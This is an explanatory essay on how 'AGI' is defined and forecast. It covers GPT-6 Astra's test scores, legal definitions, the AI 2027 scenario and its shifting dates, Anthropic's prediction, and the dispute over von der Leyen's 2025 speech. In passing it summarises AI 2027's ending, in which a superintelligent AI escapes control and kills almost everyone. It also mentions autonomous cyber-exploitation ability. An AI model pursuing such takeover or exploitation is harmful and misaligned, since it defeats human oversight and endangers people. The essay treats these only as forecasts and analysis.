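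Most critics accepted the test results. Marcus had called Astra "pretty impressive" in a newsletter post, which a forum user, gleem, quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also said that there would probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name.

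People could agree on an AI's test scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person. ARC Prize still said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

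How much the gap between those scores matters depends on the definition of AGI. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system remembers things by writing notes or by changing itself as it learns is a detail, and that notes had worked astonishingly well. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the difference essential, so they test long-term memory separately. They describe using very long inputs to make up for missing long-term memory as a workaround that creates an illusion of generality. A reader who agrees with Brockman will see the 99.9% as strong evidence for AGI, but one who sides with Hendrycks will want to know whether Astra can remember next month what it learned today.

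Musser found similar disagreements among other researchers. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models had reached AGI by 2023, because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing power than today's models. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, had been using Astra and said it did only things he could do himself, but faster.

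*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), published three months before the launch, argued for settling the definition before judging any such claim. It found that the systems tested in 2025 failed the well-educated adult standard, because that standard requires AI to match people across the whole range of abilities. The paper also noted that the standard doesn't specify whether an AI that performs well only when prompted should count.

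A government that had promised to act "when AGI arrives" would have been about three years late under Agüera y Arcas's definition and still waiting under Walsh's.

### Is "AGI" still a useful word?

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term and not the name of any coherent set of technologies. They also consider "AGI" empty and self-serving, since talk of its approach makes AI companies' products look more powerful than they are.

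September's events partly support them. Huang sells the processors he credited with producing AGI, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. But a speaker with something to gain can still be right, and OpenAI's leaders don't all promote the word. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before the launch, though he also said it was "sort of" here. In April, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the company's new principles put less weight on AGI than its charter did.

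Each definition of AGI can still rule things out, so "empty" is also too strong a word. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, a 2025 claim that GPT-5 was AGI would have been wrong, because the model fell 43 points short.

Ord thinks the word "AGI" is useful from a distance but less useful close up. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which has a clear outline from the valley but no definite edge for a climber who walks into it. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares it to the destination of a drive to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York only needs to know to head for the Bay Area, but near the end of the drive has to know whether to go to San Francisco or San Jose.

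AI might meet the loosest common definition of AGI five years before it meets the strictest. A gap of that size would have mattered little in 2016, when researchers' forecasts for machines that could do every task centred on the 2060s. It matters much more to someone who now expects AGI in 2028, because it is longer than the time left until then.

The surveys fit this view poorly, because in 2016 researchers gave dates 77 years apart for two descriptions of nearly the same event. Even when the event seemed distant, they didn't have one clear idea of it. If the order and framing of the questions caused most of that gap, however, the problem was more with the forecasts than with the word.

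Ord and Irving better explain why a vague term served researchers for so long, but Bender and Hanna are more helpful for interpreting an announcement like Huang's, from which a government can learn almost nothing. On either view, an official in December 2026 has good reason to ask a forecaster what ability or effect they mean by "AGI".

### What a court or agency could do with each definition

The vagueness of "AGI" has already caused trouble in a contract. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave the companies different rights once AGI arrived, so they needed a way to tell when that had happened. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a press report that the two companies had considered AGI to be AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A court could have an accountant check this, but profit measures commercial success rather than intelligence. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone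 also generates billions in value. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. By September 2026 Stratechery's interviewer believed that AGI was no longer part of the agreement.

Legislators face a harder problem, because a law binds companies that never agreed to its terms. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids, and a ban on building AI that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work" would be open to that challenge. Congress could authorize an agency to define the term more exactly. If Congress just left the term ambiguous, the agency's definition would be harder to defend in court, because since 2024 federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

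Some legislators have avoided the problem by regulating something they can measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶. A regulator can check the figure in a company's records before the model goes on sale. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to a model's ability. As methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, and those models may fall below the threshold.

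A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence must *greatly* exceed people in *virtually all* domains. Much of what the senators call superintelligence is what other people call AGI, so a witness who told them that superintelligence was ten years away might mean a far more powerful system than the one in their bill.

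Anyone who drafts a superintelligence bill, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did in September 2026, has to decide how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligence. A law with a threshold as high as Bostrom's may not apply until the AI is already beyond anyone's control, but one with a much lower threshold could cover ordinary commercial products.

A vague term does less harm in a law that only requires officials to plan. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee can study several meanings of the term at once, because its choice of definition doesn't affect any company's rights.

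| Definition | What an official would have to establish | When the evidence would exist |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in profit | The company's earnings | After the sales |
| More than 10²⁶ training calculations | The computing power used | Before release |
| 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests | Scores from graders whom both sides accept | After testing |
| OpenAI's charter | Which work is valuable, and whether AI does most of it better | After a long dispute about the economy |
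| Bostrom's superintelligence | AI's great superiority in nearly every field | Possibly too late to act |
| Karnofsky's shorter definition | A change as large as the industrial revolution | Once the change is under way |

The tests by Hendrycks and colleagues look the most promising of the definitions based on ability, but they would need work before an agency could enforce them. Different graders can reach different scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept, so the agency would have to appoint its own. A threshold of 100% would also be easy to avoid. Keeping a musical beat is worth one point, so a developer could stay outside the law by making a model that lacks only that ability.

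A regulator may not need to define AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before it, including AI that can engineer a pandemic, attack power grids or carry out AI research without people. OpenAI already uses a similar threshold for its own models. Axios reports that Astra was the first to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. An agency could test for that ability before a model's release without deciding whether to call the model AGI.

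## A single year as a forecast: the case of AI 2027

A forecaster can define an event exactly and still mislead people by attaching a single year to it. The best-known case is AI 2027, a detailed story about the next few years of AI, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. Many people took the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027, although Kokotajlo thought at the time that it would more likely come later.

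### What a named year can mean

| What the speaker may mean | What follows |
|---|---|
| Median date | The event has an even chance of happening by then |
| Most likely year | No other single year has a higher chance, but the chance may be small |
| Earliest plausible year | The event is very unlikely to happen sooner |
| Date in an illustrative story | The writer thinks it could happen then |
| Target | Someone wants it to happen then, or no sooner |

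The median forecast for superhuman AI is usually later than the most likely year, because the AI can't arrive before today but could be decades late. Suppose it needs three more advances, each of which takes a year if it goes to plan and has a 70% chance of doing so. The chance of finishing in three years is 34% (0.7³). The other 66% is spread over delays of anything from a few months to several decades, so each later year has a small chance. Year three is therefore the most likely year, but the median is later because a longer wait is more likely than not.

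A step-by-step story tends to end on the early date, because a writer who picks the most likely next event each time will have every advance happen on schedule. Eli Lifland, a co-author, described a related problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). If something startling has a 3% chance of happening each month, it has an 84% chance of happening at least once in five years (1 − 0.97⁶⁰), but a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. Lifland and his co-authors therefore tried to get the main points right and accepted that many details were improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs have in the story.

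### Why 2027 stayed in the title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Early in 2027 its AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals a copy. By December the AI is superintelligent. The story then splits into two endings. In the one Kokotajlo and colleagues thought more likely, OpenBrain keeps racing China, and the AI directs the building of robots and factories for two years, then kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to safer methods, and people survive.

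Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors worried a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. But they didn't think the two endings were equally realistic. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from a research institute that works on AI risk, called the happier ending "an exercise in hope" and asked for it to be labeled that way.

The year 2027 began as Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started drafting in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had persuaded him that AI would take longer to get from good test scores to real work. Lifland's own median at publication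 was 2031.

By then the draft was nearly finished. Kokotajlo has said that the team considered moving the story back a year but decided that this would take a lot of work and change none of its implications. 2027 was still his most likely year, and "AI 2027" explains the difference in its first footnote.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, was more open about the uncertainty over the year on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that fast. At publication, 2027 was the lead author's most likely year, but his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. For the team as a whole, 2027 was a fast case.

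Lifland has defended the choice, saying he thinks a story can fairly use the most likely year if that year falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and its authors are open about having done so. 2027 meets the first condition, but it is less clear that the second is met, since few people who hear a title go on to read the footnotes. AI 2027 added a note near the top of its page in November 2025, saying that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

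### What the vice president took from it

Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026 that Vice President JD Vance had read AI 2027, and he appeared to refer to it in an interview in May 2025. When the interviewer asked about pausing AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and then "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

A LessWrong post, *se gyges response to ai 2027*, quotes this answer as evidence that the story backfired. It argues that if the story was meant to make officials like Vance take a pause seriously, it failed completely, because he came away thinking about the arms race. The criticism has some force, but the characters face Vance's question too, when a committee of officials and executives has to vote on slowing down while China is only months behind.

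Vance's answer was about the race, not the date, so it doesn't show whether he took 2027 as a forecast, a warning or a figure of speech.

### The "delay" of January 2026

At the end of 2025, AI 2027's authors released a new forecasting model, and in January several newspapers reported that the forecasters had changed their minds. A Guardian story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Further down, the Irish Examiner did explain that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines.

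The business magazine Inc. went further in its article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which opened by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives eight months after that date, and the deaths come in 2030, in only one of the two endings.

The AI Futures Project replied later in January by listing three misunderstandings. Some articles had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. Others had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a different kind of figure from the new one, such as a median. Several had also attributed the default forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's assumptions and had a note beside it saying so.

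Comparing like with like gives a much smaller delay.

| Forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |
| Superintelligence, according to Inc. | April 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |

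The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Their mistake was easy to make because Kokotajlo and his co-authors hadn't reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They admitted this and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default.

The January change looks modest beside the longer history of Kokotajlo's forecasts that the project also published. His median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to about 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The first two medians are rough because the project inferred them from the probabilities he had given for 2040.

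### The forecasts move back

Within three months, Kokotajlo and Lifland had reversed direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved their median dates for the Automated Coder earlier. The Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. They moved the dates earlier again in August.

| Median for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
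|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, and he revised that to every four. He also cut the task length he expected an Automated Coder to handle with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. In August the team added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates.

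The August figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Before August, the forecasters had not agreed on whether to predict what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, so their figures rested on different assumptions. In August they decided to assume that nobody would slow AI down.

AGI is a later milestone with its own dates. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median for it about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo's to about mid-2029 and Lifland's to about mid-2033. A reader who took "November 2027" in August as a return to the original forecast would have confused AI that can replace programmers with AI that can match experts at nearly everything.

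A reader also can't find the time between two milestones by subtracting one median from the other. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for the Automated Coder and AGI were three years apart, but that his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. The figures differ because the AGI date has to allow for long delays both before and after the Automated Coder. An official who counted on three years' notice after the first milestone would probably get less than half that.

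That interview also shows how quickly a named year becomes outdated. AXRP published it in August 2026, but Lifland gave the January figures, including Kokotajlo's median of 2029 for the Automated Coder. By August, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2027.

In July 2026 the group followed AI 2027 with AI 2040, which Axios describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement. The year in the new title is a target, but someone who read only the two titles could conclude that the group had moved its prediction back by 13 years.

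### One forecast, four presidential terms

Ord's example of a broad forecast also shows how little a single year conveys. The forecast, which Kokotajlo made in early 2026, had an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. As Forethought presents it, the most likely year for AGI was 2028, but the chance of AGI by then was only 27%, and the median was 2030. Ord then divided the forecast by presidential term.

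| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later or never | 24% | – |

Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI, 2028, falls in the current presidential term, but his forecast makes AGI more likely to arrive in the next term than in this one. He could truthfully have told the current administration that AGI was most likely to come "in 2028" or "under your successor". Because the answer depends on whether he counts in years or in terms, an official shouldn't build a plan on either statement.

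Ord considers the median a better summary than the most likely year, though still a poor one. He thinks almost everyone who heard "four years" in early 2026 would have understood something like three to five. He prefers "no idea when it will happen", but admits this undersells the forecast. It is useful for an administration to know that there is a 28% chance of AGI before it leaves office.

### A year heard as a deadline

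Ord thinks most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that the event hasn't happened, whereas academics may hope people will take it as a median. He cites no survey, but the reaction to AI 2027 fits his claim, although the complaints began more than a year early.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo replied to a comment about METR's latest measurements. He wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in AI 2027 and that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a newsletter post, reproduces the exchange. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic, treated the slower forecast as an announcement. His article *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry that he had been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods".

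Marcus argued that the United States had built its national policy around a date with no sound analysis behind it. His evidence is that the story's talking points had "resonated" in Washington, which does not show that any decision depended on 2027. He also wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". That forecast is far more confident than Kokotajlo's, which still left a 28% chance.

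The larger worry is lost credibility once the year has passed. Marcus warns in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people may ignore a true alarm later, as the villagers did with the boy who cried wolf. Ord, who takes the risks much more seriously than Marcus, also expects some people to dismiss the whole field in 2027, because so many media outlets reported the scenario as a precise prediction.

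How much credibility AI 2027 ought to lose depends on what it forecast. According to Lifland, in early 2026 Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Suppose a listener trusts him and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic gives 2%. If 2027 ends without AGI, Kokotajlo had put 80% on that outcome and the sceptic 98%, so the listener's trust in Kokotajlo should fall from 50% to about 45% (0.80 ÷ 1.78). But a listener who believed that Kokotajlo was 95% sure of 2027 would cut that trust to about 5% (0.05 ÷ 1.03), and nearly all of that drop would come from the misreading.

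In their November 2026 forecasts, Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If the year passes without one, that would count against these forecasts much more than against the forecast of early 2026.

Some people who share the fears in *AI 2027* disliked its title from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term attention. Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have picked another title if Yudkowsky had objected in time. Kokotajlo's first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", after "What 2026 Looks Like", a set of predictions from 2021 that had held up well. With hindsight, he thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been an improvement.

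The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that the title "AI 2027" was not worth worrying about. If AI is advancing dramatically by the end of 2027, he said, nobody will mind the title, and if it isn't, "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. His argument is reasonable for specialists, but it may be too hopeful about officials who remember little besides the year.

AI 2027 defends its specificity mainly by arguing that vague claims about the future are useless in a different way. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they wanted to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", even though this meant describing just one of many possible futures. Working through a whole scenario exposed questions they had overlooked, and dated predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. They compared the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan.

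The AI 2027 forecasters have since checked their scenario against events. In April 2026 they estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August they raised this to between 70% and 90%. They also listed misses. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the Chinese government would have consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and as far as they could tell it hadn't. The forecasters are grading their own work, but outsiders can check it, which nobody could do with a forecast of "any year now".

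According to an AI Futures Project blog post, the *AI 2027* website had almost a million visitors within weeks. Lifland told AXRP that the response was far larger than he had expected, and that many people had rightly come to think AGI could arrive quickly. But he said the name had drawn more attention to the date than the team anticipated, and that fewer people than he had hoped had written good alternative scenarios.

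AI 2027 could have had all the benefits of being concrete without a year in its title, since the dates in the story would have allowed the same checks. The best argument for the title is that a blander one would have attracted fewer readers, but nobody can now test that.

### Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027"

Anthropic gave its dates without a story. In its March 2025 recommendations for the White House's AI action plan, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei had also described them as working alone for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

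The statement included a milestone and a window but no probability. Redwood Research noticed that "we expect" suggests more than 50%, while on other occasions the company used weaker words such as "could". It assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. It then translated the description into three abilities that could be checked:

- AI can carry out virtually all AI research and development without people.
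- In most scientific fields, it can do virtually all the research work that people can do remotely at any given company.
- It can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Redwood would count the prediction as false if AI clearly has none of these abilities at the start of July 2027. This test is lenient, because the prediction would remain unresolved if an AI had only one of them.

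In autumn 2025 Redwood's author gave the prediction a 6% chance. The trend in METR's measurements implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour coding tasks about half the time, which is far from replacing a research staff. The author also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to earlier milestones, so that people could check the prediction without waiting until July. On that schedule, by September 2026 AI would complete most engineering tasks that take people many months, and by December it would do virtually all research engineering.

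The predicted probability should also have fallen as time passed without powerful AI. Redwood reasoned that anyone who gave a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027 must have put at least 25% on its arrival before October 2026. If October came without it and nothing else had changed, the chance of arrival by early 2027 would fall to about 33% (0.25 ÷ 0.75).

METR has since estimated faster progress at Anthropic, which undercuts the trend behind Redwood's 6%. But Amodei's own dates seem to have slipped. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* reports that in 2026 he estimated one or two years, which extends past early 2027.

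As of early December 2026, the prediction window is still open, and Redwood's test is seven months away. In November, Lifland and colleagues, whose views are among the closest to Anthropic's, described superhuman AI researchers as still to come. They give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work, but their deadline is six months later than Redwood's. Anthropic's prediction therefore looks much less far-fetched than it did a year ago, but still more likely to fail than to come true. Redwood thinks one failed prediction made at 50% confidence shouldn't count too heavily against those who made it, if they admit the failure and revise their views.

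## "Experts expect": words that hide who is forecasting and how sure they are

When Anthropic wrote "we expect powerful AI systems", readers at least knew whose forecast it was and what the company sold. Officials and journalists often use phrases such as "experts expect", "we now expect" or "the consensus", which leave out both the forecaster and the probability. In May 2025 the president of the European Commission made a forecast of this kind in a budget speech, and it took a freedom of information request to find out whose it was.

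### What the word "experts" leaves out

Readers can't tell from the word "experts" which people are meant or who picked them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. That is a sensible mixture for questions about AI and society. But a reader of Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, which drew on the panel, may have pictured a computer scientist, and computer scientists made up fewer than a quarter of the experts in that survey.

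An average can also hide how far experts disagree. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A tenth of the experts gave 95% or more, and another tenth gave 10% or less. As groups, all the categories of experts gave similar answers, and so did the public, but an official who phoned two experts from the same profession could have heard almost opposite forecasts.

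An average forecast doesn't show whether experts disagree with each other or are each unsure. If ten experts each give an event a 50% chance, they all agree and are all unsure. If five are sure it will happen and five are sure it won't, the average is also 50%, but some of them may have evidence that the others lack, so an official would learn a lot by asking for their reasons.

"Expect" also blurs likelihood (how probable the event is) with confidence (how good the evidence is). Someone who has measured AI systems for years and someone who has read two articles could both say "50% by 2030". The second person's forecast is more likely to change next month, so it is a worse basis for a decision that is hard to reverse. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have official rules for stating likelihood and confidence separately, but politicians giving speeches do not.

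### The budget speech of May 2025

Ursula von der Leyen wanted the EU's next long-term budget to be more flexible. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she explained that 90% of the existing budget was allocated from the start, based on plans made in 2019 and 2020. She used AI as an example of how much had changed since. At that time, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She went on, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

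| Her words | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| "We thought", "we expect" | Whether "we" is the Commission, its advisers, AI researchers or people in general |
| "Approach" | How close AI has to come |
| "Human reasoning" | Which people, which tasks and which test |
| "Around 2050" | Whether this was a median, a most likely year or a general impression |
| "Expect" | The probability, and how good the evidence for it was |

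Some of von der Leyen's 24-year shift may have come from a change of forecaster, although the repeated "we" makes it sound as if one group had changed its mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can move entirely because different people are forecasting. Von der Leyen gave no source for 2050, but it is close to the dates that AI researchers used to give in surveys. Those researchers' date for machines that can do every task moved by only 14 years between the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2023.

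People who repeated the claim most often dropped the word "approach". MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) said von der Leyen had claimed that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning. So did the columnist Jason Walsh (2025) in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that's a problem*, who also thought she had given the speech the week before, when it was six months old. The headline of Combs's article in The National, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, referred to superintelligence, which she hadn't mentioned.

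A commenter on the LessWrong post *President of European Commission expects human-level AI* (2025) read much less into her statement. They thought she was moving towards short timelines in general, "based on what experts say", and wasn't trying to make a prediction. This may be close to what she intended, because she said next that it is "simply impossible to determine today" where innovation will have led by the end of the next budget. She stated a near date as the expectation and then, in effect, expressed very low confidence in any forecast.

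The second statement was enough to support a flexible budget. If nobody can tell what AI will do by the mid-2030s, it is unwise to commit 90% of the money in advance, whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 or in 2050. Nearly all the criticism was about the date, which added little to her argument.

### Who "we" turned out to be

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission what the statement was based on. Combs reports that the Commission eventually supplied quotations from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

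If the Commission relied on Amodei's January 2025 forecast of AI smarter than almost all people in 2026 or 2027, or a similar one, von der Leyen made the milestone easier to reach and dropped the later year. Her audience couldn't have noticed either change, because she didn't say whose forecast she was summarising.

On 10 November 2025 the campaign group published an open letter from 73 scientists in Europe, the UK and North America. The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the letter's main passages, in which the scientists call the claim "unscientific and inaccurate". They also described the three executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, check such marketing claims diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence, as RTÉ reported in *Scientists call on EU Commission President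 to withdraw AI comment*.

By the following week the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to Shrishak and Birhane (2025) in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. They argued that the problem went beyond one speech, and quoted the Commission's AI Continent plan, which describes the next generation of AI models as "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities" towards AGI. This wording is worse than von der Leyen's because it lacks even a "we" to show who expects the leap. "Towards" is also vague, since the leap could end at almost any distance from AGI.

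A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year. It was saying that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios".

The spokesperson had a point about "approach", which is weaker than "reach". But "Now we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction on any ordinary reading, even if it is unclear what it predicts. The spokesperson replaced that prediction with a claim about which way forecasts had moved and a promise of foresight. Both were easy to defend, and von der Leyen could have used them in May to argue for flexibility.

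### The speech and the letter, a year later

The "next year" in the speech is 2026, which is almost over. In September, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof as correct. The hypothesis had been open since 1859, and proving it takes reasoning that almost no human can match.

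That still doesn't settle whether AI has "approached human reasoning", because von der Leyen named no test. Two people could accept every test result and still disagree. One who judges reasoning by hard mathematics would say AI has gone well past most people, while one who shares Toby Walsh's doubts about GPT-6 Astra might say it reasons differently and less reliably. If von der Leyen had said that AI would prove a famous open conjecture by the end of 2026, her critics would now have to admit she was right.

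On any reasonable meaning of "approach", though, the speech looks better in December 2026 than it did when the scientists objected to it, and the letter's word "inaccurate" looks harder to defend. In November 2025 the signatories could fairly call the forecast unsupported, but they couldn't know it was wrong because 2026 had not begun.

They also set a standard that no forecaster could meet. The letter contrasted the executives' claims with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove when something will be invented. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* summarises the letter as saying that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. Relevant data did exist, and Redwood Research used METR's measurements that autumn in its 6% forecast on Anthropic's "powerful AI". Citing this forecast would have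 been a better objection to the executives' claims than citing their motives, because Redwood gave a number and explained how it reached it.

Early dates also came from people with nothing to sell. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task by 2027, which is a far higher bar than approaching human reasoning. A 10% chance doesn't justify saying "we expect", but it is too large for a budget planner to ignore.

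The letter opens with "We, experts in artificial intelligence (AI) and its societal impacts", so the signatories too asked readers to trust them as experts. CADE lists their fields as cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology. An open letter collects only the names of people who agree with it, so neither 73 nor 200 signatures shows what share of researchers held the view. The passages quoted from the letter give no date or probability, so it is as hard to score as the speech.

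Others then made the critics' view sound more general than it was. *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*, a summary on the news-reading site Feedbagel, says her date contradicted a "scientific consensus" that parity with human intelligence was unlikely before 2050. There was no such consensus. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers' even-chance date fell before 2050 when the question was about tasks and after 2050 when it was about occupations.

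The critics were right about procedure. The president of the Commission shouldn't present the views of three company heads as what "we" expect, and the public shouldn't need a formal request to find out whose views they were. Her forecast has held up fairly well, but that doesn't excuse the sourcing, because listeners in May 2025 couldn't tell it from a bad one.

The critics' fear that von der Leyen would simply carry the AI companies' message looks less justified. In September 2026, Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* reported that she wanted to pace the development of the most advanced models because of how disruptive they could be. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*, reports that the EU would begin by bringing the companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development. The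 companies will presumably offer forecasts there too.

### How far to discount an interested forecaster

An official can take a chief executive's forecast into account without fully believing it. Suppose the official gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving next year, and an executive then says it will arrive. If executives would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the official should raise the estimate to 69% (0.18 ÷ 0.26). If executives have so much to gain from saying it that they would also do so 60% of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise only to 27% (0.18 ÷ 0.66).

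These figures are invented, but they show that a financial interest weakens a forecast as evidence without making it evidence for the opposite. Forecasts from three executives are also much weaker evidence than forecasts from three independent witnesses, particularly when one executive's company sells the chips that the other two companies need.

Three months after von der Leyen's speech, the panel's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Many of those who gave higher figures cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within "a year or year and a half". Experts who gave low figures mostly left this out or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement.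 One expert preferred the view of the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

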